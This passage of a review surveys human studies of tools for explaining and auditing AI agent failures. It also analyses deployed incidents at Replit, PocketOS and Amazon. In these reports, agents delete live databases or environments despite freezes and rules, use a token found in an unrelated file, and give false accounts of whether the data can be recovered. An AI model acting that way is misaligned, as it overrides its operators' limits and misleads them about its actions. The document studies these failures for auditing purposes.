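Only the difference between naming the objects and giving no explanation was statistically significant. Participants still made more use of the named objects than of the heat map. In their written reasons, 71% of the named-objects group referred to the same kinds of information as the explanation, compared with 21% of the heat map group, who often relied on what the agent had done before. The heat map showed where the agent expected to do well, rather than which parts of its input had influenced it, so it was not a saliency map.

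To produce these explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained an extra model for each source of reward alongside the agent. Each model learned how strongly its source affected each action:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $r^c_{t+1}$ is the reward from source $c$ after the action, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. When the researchers combined the extra models to predict the agent's own moves, they were right 72% of the time. An explanation can thus help people even if the model behind it often disagrees with the agent, but an auditor who has to explain one particular failure can't afford a 28% chance of such a disagreement.

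### Altered game states

A 2021 experiment tested whether people could use altered game states to find a faulty agent. Sixty people compared two Space Invaders agents, one of which could not see its own ship. The agents had similar scores, and the researchers had chosen a fault that was hard to notice from watching them play. Participants first watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was faulty. They then studied ten screens from each agent's game. Each screen appeared next to an altered version, meant to show a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently, and an image highlighting what had changed.

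For half of the participants, a neural network generated altered screens that stayed close to the originals. The others saw the closest match from 25 million recorded screens. The table shows how many people in each group identified the faulty agent:

| Altered screens | After the videos | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Closest recorded match | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

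Nobody in the first group had identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60% did so after seeing the generated screens. The clue was that the faulty agent's ship never moved in them. The researchers give very different p-values for what appears to be the same improvement. But a rise from 17 to 27 would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time, regardless of how individual answers changed. The difference between the two groups' final results would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

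The recorded screens often differed from the original in many ways. Some had extra aliens, and others came from a game that had just restarted. In some, the faulty agent's ship was in a new position, which hid the fault. An auditor who compares a failed run with the most similar successful run in the logs has the same problem, because the two may differ in many ways. A replay that changes only one fact is easier to interpret.

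The experiment had no group with ordinary saliency maps, so it can't show that altered states work better than those maps. The altered screens also came with highlighting, and in the group with generated screens, the most common answer (34% of responses) was that participants had used mostly the highlights. These highlights marked what would have to change for the agent to act differently, which may be more useful to an auditor than marking what influenced its action.

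In a 2023 experiment with Pac-Man, online participants tried to recognize what three working agents were trying to do. One agent earned the most from eating blue ghosts, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one earned a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five screens for each agent and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. A control group saw only the original screens. The other two groups could also see altered versions, generated for one group by the method from the Space Invaders experiment and for the other by a newer method.

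Out of three possible points, the control group, which saw no altered screens, averaged 0.80, the group with the older method 1.18 and the group with the newer method 1.65. The newer method's group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the older method's group (p = 0.038), even though agents given the newer method's altered screens took the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time.

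Part of the improvement may be due to which participants were excluded. Each group began with 30 people. The researchers excluded anyone who looked at no altered screens, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This removed seven people from the group with the newer method, two from the group with the older one and none from the control group. If the excluded people were the least attentive, removing them gave the newer method's group an advantage unrelated to the explanations.

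Recognizing the agents' strategies did not help participants judge which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, and the three groups did about equally well. The researchers point out that people often assume an agent that survives longer will score more, although an aggressive one can earn more by eating blue ghosts. To choose well, participants had to understand the game as well as the agent. Similarly, an auditor who knows when an agent will delete records must still understand the company's systems to judge the harm.

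### Comparing scores across experiments

The Pac-Man researchers compare their results with those of two similar studies. People achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps and 60% with reward bars, compared with about 50% with the Pac-Man researchers' altered screens. These figures do not establish a ranking of the three types of explanation, because they come from different participants and experiments. The saliency study also found that people did no better with the maps than with the selected screens alone, so the 37% cannot be credited to the maps.

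Final scores depend heavily on how hard the task is. The table shows this for three of the experiments described above:

| Task | No explanation | Best explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the faulty one of two Space Invaders agents | 57% | 90% | 33 |
| Predict two moves in the grid | 55% | 86% | 31 |
| Recognize the strategies of three Pac-Man agents | 27% | 55% | 28 |

The final scores range from 55% to 90%, but the gains over no explanation are nearly the same. Neither the scores nor the gains rank the explanations fairly, because the tasks differ in how easy they are to guess. Someone guessing would pick the faulty Space Invaders agent half the time but would seldom choose the right objects for all three Pac-Man agents. To find out which explanation works better, researchers have to give similar people the same task with the same agent and change only the explanation.

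### Satisfaction and performance

The people who learned the most were not always the most satisfied. In the Pac-Man experiment, the control group rated its explanations 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the group with the older method (p = 0.004). The researchers had expected the newer method to be more satisfying than no altered screens, but the p-value was 0.996. The test was one-sided, so a value this close to 1 is strong evidence that the newer method was less satisfying. Some participants complained about visual errors in the altered screens, and the extra work of interpreting the screens may also have lowered the ratings.

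Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. LIME received the highest average rating on movie reviews, where it improved students' predictions of the model's output by only one percentage point. Across all the methods, they estimated that rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 on a 7-point scale changed a student's chance of predicting the model's output on an edited review by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings may be slightly informative or not informative at all.

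In the grid experiment, people who read about the dangerous objects made the most correct predictions and also rated their explanations the easiest to understand, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.00 for the heat map. But they gave these ratings after learning whether their predictions were right, so their success may have made them like the explanations more.

A company choosing an auditing tool could give its auditors past failures with known causes and count how many they diagnose correctly with each tool. It could learn more from this than from surveying them on which display they prefer, because their preferences would be a poor guide.

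### From games to language agents

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to investigate why a simulated car acted as it did. The model can use the simulator to test what would have happened if another car had been absent or had turned earlier. In the paper's example, a car changes lanes after another merges in front of it. When the model removes the merging car and reruns the scene, the first car stays in its lane, so the explanation names the merging car as the cause.

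Compared with the baseline explanations, this method raised scores for perceived correctness by at least 7.7% with all five language models tested, and raised accuracy in predicting the car's goal by 23% with four of them. But another language model gave the scores and made the predictions. Unlike the participants in the strategy game, a model can take in a long explanation without tiring or running out of time, so these results can't replace a test with human auditors.

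Whether the findings from games apply to language agents depends partly on what the observer can see. A saliency map could point to the switch in Sokoban because it was on the screen, but it could not point to the delete permission in the deletion run, which was not in the agent's context. Naming a missing condition might therefore have a greater advantage over highlighting for an auditor than for the Sokoban players. But an auditor with the full trace starts with much more information than someone watching a silent video of a game. The agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning may already reveal much of what an explanation would add, which would make any improvement smaller.

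The reward bars would be hard to reproduce for a language agent. The strategy game's agent calculated a separate expected reward for each outcome, so the researchers could display these numbers. A language agent has no such numbers, and an expectation stated in its reasoning might not have affected its choice.

A language agent's instructions and plans can also affect its actions as much as its surroundings do. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods for explaining single predictions can't be applied to agents unchanged, because an agent's actions also depend on its goals, its plans and the order of events. If the employee in the deletion run had asked the agent to count the inactive accounts instead of clearing them out, the agent would have had no reason to delete anything, even if the page, the archive service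 and the permission had been the same. An auditor who received only a list of facts about the company's systems would not see that the deletion depended on the employee's request.

Some of the difficulties people had in these experiments had little to do with games. People given two kinds of explanation ran out of time, and an auditor given a long trace, a heatmap and a full list of permissions could be similarly overwhelmed. Comparisons in which many things had changed at once also confused people. An auditor's tool could avoid both problems by first showing the one change that would have prevented the failure, and keeping the rest of the record available for checking.

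## Human studies of people diagnosing language agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to test diagnostic tools on people who had to work out what a language agent had done wrong. These studies are closer to an auditor's job than experiments with games, but most had 20 participants or fewer. A single tool might show new facts about the environment, rearrange and summarize the record, and let the user rerun the agent, so any of these could explain why people did better.

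### What users ask for

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who had used coding agents for over a year: eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers. Most looked at the record only after a run finished, though some watched individual steps when a task was risky or ambiguous. They wanted to see how the agent divided up the task, which tools it used and what state it left things in. Many distrusted the agent's summaries because they often described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them.

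They also said that logs showed symptoms, such as a failed command, without connecting them to the plan or the earlier step that had caused them. When an agent went wrong, they could either let it continue and risk further errors, or restart it and lose the good work. They wanted to go back to a specific step, correct it and carry on from there.

Developers of multi-agent systems describe similar problems. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight of them for *DiLLS*. One often worked out by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the logs did not record this. Another pointed out that a later action can make up for a failed one, so an error message in the middle of a run may not matter. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

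People's requests are weak evidence of what would help them, as the ratings in the game experiments showed. But experiments provide some support for the interviewees' distrust of agents' summaries.

### Errors that people miss

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In one run, according to the log, the agent had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

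Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

In a follow-up experiment, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They used three displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the links and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasized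 the process most.

The researchers prepared these displays by hand. They marked a requirement as met if the trace included a statement that the agent had met it, even when that statement was false. A checklist made this way repeats any false statement in the trace. In the restaurant case, it would have shown the three items as met.

They then built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Judging the display by speed and confidence would therefore overstate its usefulness.

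### A report that names the cause

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reports the largest improvements. Joshi ran a GPT-4 coding agent 87 times on programming problems and collected 32 failures. A system built on GPT-4 sorts each failure into a category and writes a report with a diagram of the run, the root cause, a small change that would have led to success, and recommended fixes.

Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each examined three failures. They saw one as a raw trace, one as a raw trace with an explanation from a general-purpose model of their choice, and one as a structured report. They then explained what had gone wrong and proposed a fix, which two expert reviewers rated.

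| | Raw trace | Trace and general model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause named, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause named, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Quality of fix (1–5), technical | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Quality of fix (1–5), non-technical | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

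Participants were asked to state the cause and the fix, but the report already stated both, so their scores mainly show that people can read a diagnosis and repeat it. This is useful when the diagnosis is right, but the system put only 26 of the 32 failures in the correct category. Joshi does not say how participants did when their report was wrong. They might have noticed the mistake or reached the wrong conclusion faster, in three minutes instead of eight.

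Each person saw only one failure in each format, so every percentage in the table is based on ten answers. Joshi chose failures of different types and difficulty but does not say whether each failure was rotated among the formats. If the easier failures tended to come with the structured report, the report would look better than it was. People must also have received partial credit, because the accuracy scores have standard deviations of 8 to 18 percentage points, and all-or-nothing scores averaging 42% would have a standard deviation of about 50. Joshi does not explain how partial credit was given.

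Some figures in the text do not match the tables. According to the abstract, people proposed fixes with 73% higher accuracy than with raw traces, but the ratings in the table rose by 65% for technical participants and 171% for the others. The text attributes 43.8% of the failures to planning, but the table of failures lists only one planning failure out of 32. The classifier's stated accuracy of 82.1% matches 23 correct out of 28, not 26 out of 32. These mismatches don't reverse the result, but they are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

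The gains cannot come from extra information about state, because the raw traces also recorded the run's settings. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent reached the limit set on how many rounds it could take, which was as low as one in some runs. That limit is a fact about the agent's surroundings, so a report that identifies it as the cause is a state-level explanation. The report gave people GPT-4's judgment, based on the trace, of which setting mattered. Joshi describes no replay to confirm that the suggested change would have made the run succeed.

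### The same record in a different layout

Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Each action is a node, arrows show the order and dependencies, and failed actions are red. The researchers compared VibeTrace with the ordinary text display of OpenCode, the coding agent it works with, using excerpts from ten real coding sessions. For each excerpt, they wrote a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it.

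Twenty people answered five questions using a diagram and five using text. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped the displays, so every excerpt was shown both ways. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with the text, and they took 44.0 seconds per question with the diagram compared with 99.7 with the text. Both differences were statistically significant.

Because the excerpts were the same in both displays, the difference can't be due to some failures being easier to diagnose. This is firmer evidence than Joshi provides, although the effect is smaller. But the multiple-choice questions listed the possible causes, which an auditor would have to think of unaided. The tool's designers also wrote the questions and chose the excerpts, each of which covered only part of a run.

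Yan and colleagues also observed eight experienced users working with the whole tool. One user had asked an agent to compare two ways of designing a chat application and present the results as a web page. The agent did the research but never produced the page. The diagram showed three red nodes. One marked a temporary limit on web searches, which had no further effect. The others marked a shell command the system rejected as too long and a call to an unavailable tool.

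The last two both happened because nobody had given the agent the tool for writing files. It had tried to save its notes by putting their full text into a shell command, and then had called the missing tool anyway. The user learned this from the agent's summary at the end of the run, after looking at the individual errors. This fact about the agent's environment showed up in the trace because a missing tool produces errors. In the deletion run, the unnecessary permission produced no error, so the diagram would have no red node to draw attention to it.

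Sheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of organizing the record of a run. They had 12 developers diagnose failures of a multi-agent system with two versions of the same interface. One version, DiLLS, arranged a run into plans, actions and detailed logs, and the other showed only the logs in order. With DiLLS, participants identified more potential errors and reported less mental effort.

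However, DiLLS adds content as well as structure. It prompts the system's coordinating model to report on its progress and explain why plans failed, then displays the answers. These answers are the model's own statements and have the weaknesses that users complained about in the interviews. Counting potential errors is also an imperfect measure of diagnosis, because a developer who lists five harmless flaws scores higher than one who finds only the flaw that caused the failure.

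### Recording what changed in the code

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026), a debugger for coding agents, comes closest to showing people the environment's state. It saves the code after every tool call and displays what changed. It also presents the agent's run as two parallel conversations, one between the harness and the model and one between the harness and the tools, with each message summarized in one sentence by a language model.

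Hutter and Pradel tested the debugger with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used the debugger, and six read the agents' log files in a code editor. Participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent added a feature to a budgeting program, then kept making the same edit until the run ended. They then had 12 minutes to find a bug in the harness for each of two other failed runs.

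| Task | Log files | Debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the run, median score | 64% | 67% |
| Bug that left code changes unapplied | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |
| Bug that blocked a connection to a container | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 people |

The debugger group had only five people for the bugs because the researchers excluded one who already knew both agents. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference on each bug, but the counts are too small to support this. If the debugger had no effect, a gap at least as large as one of six against three of five would arise about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Combining the two bugs lowers this to about 7%, but that calculation treats each person's two answers as independent.

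The unapplied changes still illustrate what a record of state can add. The agent proposed a repair and the tool returned a success message, but the code stayed the same. Anyone who read only the messages would conclude that the repair had been applied and had failed to fix the problem. The saved copies showed that the code had not changed, which shading the success message could not have revealed.

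The debugger group did just as well on the connection bug, even though a history of code changes would probably do little to explain why a program couldn't reach a container, the isolated environment where the software ran. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the summaries and the layout, which Hutter and Pradel also credit. With five or six people in a group, the experiment can't separate these influences.

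The debugger's average frustration rating was 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the log files. Participants found the debugger less frustrating even on the questions about the run, which both groups answered about equally well. The experiment did not test the debugger's ability to pause a live agent and edit its messages, because participants examined finished runs.

### Editing messages and rerunning the agents

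*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets people intervene in the work of a team of agents. It saves the agents' state before each message, so the user can return to any message, change it and let the agents continue from there. A chart shows where each new attempt branches off. The saved state is approximate. For the agent that browses the web, it includes the page's address and scroll position, but not the website's internal state.

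Six people with experience of language models first tried to find the errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. In one run, the agents had to find how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season, but they often gave the figure for a more famous teammate. Each participant had 15 minutes per run and used the full tool for one and a version without resets or the chart for the other.

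Participants described the errors equally well with both versions of the tool. On average, they spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they changed anything, which left little time to learn from reruns. Five of the six still preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages. As in the game experiments, people's preferences did not match a measurable gain.

Another eight people then received a list of the errors and the correct answer, and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to that answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan, for example by suggesting that the agents use a Python library to look for the statistics.

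Only two of the eight participants reached the correct answer, and both had edited a message near the start of the run. Others edited later messages and couldn't tell whether their edits had made a difference, because the agents' behavior also varies between runs. Epperson and colleagues recommend repeating an edit several times to see whether it works reliably, but the experiment did not include repeats, so the two successes could partly be luck.

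Some edits failed because participants did not know how the agents worked. The web agent could carry out only one step per instruction, so a request to visit three websites could not succeed, but the messages did not mention this limit. Participants could also have changed an agent's settings, including its standing instructions and model, but none did. They seemed to worry about breaking something they did not understand. A tool that lets users intervene on state may therefore not be enough if they don't know what each setting does.

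### What the agent treated as settled

An agent can go wrong by acting as if it knows something that it never found out. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method that looks for this. It divides the user's request into separate requirements. For each requirement $r$ at each step $t$, it then records three yes-or-no values. $\beta_t(r)$ is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. $\epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r)$ is 1 if the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it, and $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r)$ is 1 if something the environment returned supports it. The combination determines a label:

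| Agent treats it as settled | Support in the agent's own text | Support from the environment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| No | At least one source of support | | Missed evidence |

A language model proposes the values and must cite the part of the trace that supports each one. A fixed program rejects a value if the cited part is missing or unsuitable, then assigns the labels. "Ungrounded" and the three kinds of missed evidence count as mismatches.

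The aquarium task shows how a mismatch could arise. One requirement is the price of a daily ticket for the five-year-old. Suppose the agent opens a page that lists only adult prices, then calculates the family's savings using a youth price of $20. In this calculation, the agent treats the price as settled, so $\beta_t(r) = 1$. No page has returned a youth price, so $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}_t(r) = 0$. If nothing the agent has written so far gives a source for the $20, then $\epsilon^{\text{int}}_t(r) = 0$ and the label is "ungrounded". Half of the participants in that situation failed to check the price, but an auditor who saw this label would know to check it.

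If the agent first wrote a note that youth tickets cost $20, the method might treat the note as internal support and instead label the requirement "self-grounded", which is not a mismatch, even though the price would still be a guess.

In the deletion run, the method would probably find nothing wrong with the agent's reliance on the backup. The employee's request did not mention a backup, so having one might not be among the requirements. If the method did add that requirement, the instruction page's false statement would count as support from the environment, because a tool returned the page. The method compares the agent's actions with the trace, which includes that statement.

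Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 32 runs in which three agents answered 12 questions. A person built the same kind of step-by-step report directly from each trace. Under a strict standard that counted any discrepancy as an error, the method's reports matched 82% of the entries. Reports that a language model wrote from a single prompt matched 6%. The researchers then had a model turn each type of report into a short explanation, and compared these with explanations written directly from the trace. The table shows the share that received a favorable human rating:

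| Basis of the explanation | At least partly faithful to the trace | Good overall |
|---|---|---|
| The method's report | 100% | 97% |
| Report from a single prompt | 87% | 55% |
| Trace only | 54% | 31% |

Checking each statement against the trace thus seems to produce much more accurate accounts than simply asking a model to explain a run. The third row also bears on the common shortcut of using a model in place of human raters. Vineis and colleagues had another language model rate the explanations, and of the 23 trace-only explanations that both it and the human rated, the model approved of 83% overall, compared with 22% for the human. A model rater can therefore rate fluent explanations far too highly.

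The raters in this experiment judged whether explanations were accurate, complete and clear, but they did not have to find errors. Vineis and colleagues say that detecting failures is not the method's main purpose. An explanation can get top marks on all three criteria without helping an auditor. For example, an explanation of the deletion run could describe every step correctly without mentioning that the page was outdated.

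### Separating the causes of improvement

The experiments that compared two displays, or a display with a raw log, differed in what they added:

| Experiment | New facts about the environment | New layout | Summaries or diagnosis by a model | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi | No | Yes | Yes, including the cause and the fix | No |
| Yan and colleagues, questionnaire | No | Yes | Not the main difference | No |
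| Sheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, including the agents' view of their progress | No |
| Hutter and Pradel | Yes, code changes after each tool call | Yes | Yes, one sentence per message | Available, but not tested |
| Epperson and colleagues, finding errors | No | Yes, an overview chart | No | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of layout, because the VibeTrace questionnaire study varied little else. A model's diagnosis may have a larger effect, but only one study (Joshi) tested this, and it did not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the diagram. Being able to rerun agents did not improve people's descriptions of errors, but the test was weak, with only six people given 15 minutes each. Only one row of the table involves new facts about state, and these were presented together with a new layout and summaries.

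None of these experiments compared a plain list of facts about the environment with a list that also gave each fact's tested effect. An auditor given only a list of the agent's permissions might work out their effects without being told.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given people both token-level saliency and state-level attribution for the same failures of a language agent. In their work on token scores for long contexts, Tan and colleagues judged for themselves whether their heatmaps explained a failure, so they did not test whether other people could use them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) scores eight meaningful pieces of an agent's prompt, such as an outdated credit ID or the result of an order lookup, instead of individual tokens. It tests every combination of these pieces but involves no human auditors.

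Its results do suggest a problem for displays that list causes one at a time. Information that should not have affected the action accounted for 15% of the measured influence when the analysis scored each piece separately, and 35% when it allowed for three-way combinations. For example, an outdated credit ID might have little influence alone but much more when combined with a genuine order lookup, so auditors who saw only the separate scores could dismiss it.

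Researchers could compare types of explanation directly by showing four groups the same failed runs in the same layout. The first group would see the trace, the second the trace with shaded tokens, the third the trace with a plain list of permissions and settings, and the fourth the same list with the tested effect of each item. Participants would name the cause and propose a change, and the researchers would replay the run with that change to see whether it worked. Some of the explanations should be wrong, to test whether participants notice.

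The runs should also include failures that look like successes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed with no sign of failure. In earlier interviews and observations with 12 people, users could describe being less careful in general but often did not recognize it at the time. An auditor usually knows that something went wrong, but the deletion run ended with a success message, so someone first had to notice the loss.

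Such an experiment would have to be much larger than existing ones. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 60% to 80%, researchers would need about 80 diagnoses for each type of explanation, and more if each participant made several. Joshi had 20 for each format, and Hutter and Pradel had 10 to 12.

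## Failures in deployed agents and the part played by permissions

When an agent damages a live system, the companies involved often explain the failure publicly before anyone outside has seen the logs. There are fairly detailed accounts of three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026. In each, an agent took a destructive action, and at least one party blamed what the agent could access.

### Replit's shared database

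In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose users create software by describing it. Around 18 July, the agent wiped a live database of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also barred the agent from changing anything without explicit permission. The agent later wrote that it had run a database command because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty.

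The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr says that Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze, and that Lemkin had not realized the preview and live versions of his app shared a database. The agent was working on the development version, but its commands reached the live data.

It is unclear which command deleted the records. If the database was empty when the agent queried it, something had already removed them. If the query came back empty for another reason, the later command may have deleted them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data but did not identify the command. NDTV reports that he promised a postmortem.

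The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. It told Lemkin he could not restore the database, but a rollback worked the next day, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, which might explain the false statement.

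Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. In its current documentation, Replit says that the agent can read the live database but cannot change it. That restriction would protect the data even if an agent ignored another freeze. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation, which makes the agent more likely to give users correct advice about recovery.

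### PocketOS and a token made for another purpose

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single delete command. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

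Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent must have had the token's text in its context to put it in the command, but the text did not show what the token allowed. A heatmap or a provenance graph could have pointed to the token without revealing that it worked across the whole account.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. These options limit where a token works, but apart from a login system for outside apps, Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit what a token can do. If Crane needed to manage web addresses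 for the live system, even a token limited to that system might have been able to delete its data.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The file-moving experiments suggested that an agent's answer to a question is weak evidence of why it acted. Any reasoning the agent wrote before running the command would be better evidence, but Crane's post does not include it.

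One of the rules the agent quoted also fits the case less well than the agent claimed. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent may have ignored the rule, or the rule's wording may have been too narrow to affect its choice. An auditor could test this by replacing the rule with one that covers all deletions and running the agent again.

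### Was the data lost?

In both cases, early accounts were wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Crane believed the backups had disappeared with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the database. According to Abdelwahab, the delete command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps separate copies for disasters.

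Public incident records can preserve such errors. The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes machine-written summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to significant data loss. Both summaries may have been written before the data was recovered. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a method in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports. If applied to these two entries, the method could infer causes from wrong facts about the backups.

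### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business had an outage after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a system. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, the outage lasted 13 hours and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

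The two accounts are compatible because one explains why the agent tried to delete the environment and the other explains why the attempt succeeded. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. With the intended permissions, Kiro might still have proposed the deletion, but a reviewer might have rejected it.

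Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a manual action. That may be true, but the agent's decision could still have mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with the broad permissions deletes the environment in 50 of 1,000 repairs, that an engineer with the same permissions does so in one of 1,000, and that neither can do so with the correct permissions. Correcting the permissions would prevent all 50 deletions, and giving the work to an engineer would prevent 49. In this example, the error could happen without AI, as Amazon says, but using the agent makes it far more likely, as its critics say. An auditor would need the real rates to weigh the two causes, and none of the accounts give them.

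The accounts also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites employees who said an earlier outage involved a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. Gizmodo attributes the earlier incident to Kiro. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false.

Companies can also change their explanations before outsiders see them. Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document about a later series of incidents that originally listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor. Someone removed the reference before staff were due to meet to discuss the document. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion doesn't prove the original was right, but it shows why an auditor should ask for earlier drafts as well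 as the final report.

### What the models could have read

None of the public accounts includes a complete context, so the contents of the table are partly inferred from what the parties said:

| Incident | Probably in the context before the harmful action | Probably not in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The freeze, the standing instructions and the empty query results | That the preview and live apps shared a database, and that a rollback could restore it |
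| PocketOS | The safety rules, the credential problem and the token's text | The token's scope, the lack of a delay before deletion, and the state of the backups |
| Amazon | The engineers' request | That the operator's role was broader than intended |

Token-level saliency might help explain why the agents disregarded their instructions, or why an empty result or a credential problem led to such drastic action. It could not have revealed the facts in the right-hand column, which account for much of the damage. The companies' main repairs addressed those facts. Replit separated its databases, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems, and Railway began holding deletions for 48 hours so that users can undo them. Railway made this change after seeing the PocketOS incident, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

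These repairs don't show that permissions mattered more than the agents' decisions. Companies tend to fix what they control, and Railway had built neither the agent nor the model that deleted its customer's data. The choice of incidents also favors permissions as an explanation, because an agent can't delete a database without access to it, and refused attempts seldom make the news. Published incidents therefore can't show how often broad permissions lead to harm, or how often agents attempt something destructive.

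Permissions are only one kind of state variable. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes another loss to junctions, links that redirect one folder to another. An agent that empties what looks like a temporary folder could delete files stored elsewhere, even if its permissions are appropriate for the task.

### Records an investigator needs

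In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a framework that covers both sides of such disputes. It divides causes into three groups: system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, which are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Excessive access is a contextual factor, while the PocketOS agent's unchecked guess about staging would be a cognitive error. Under the framework, both can help explain the same incident, and different parties would fix them.

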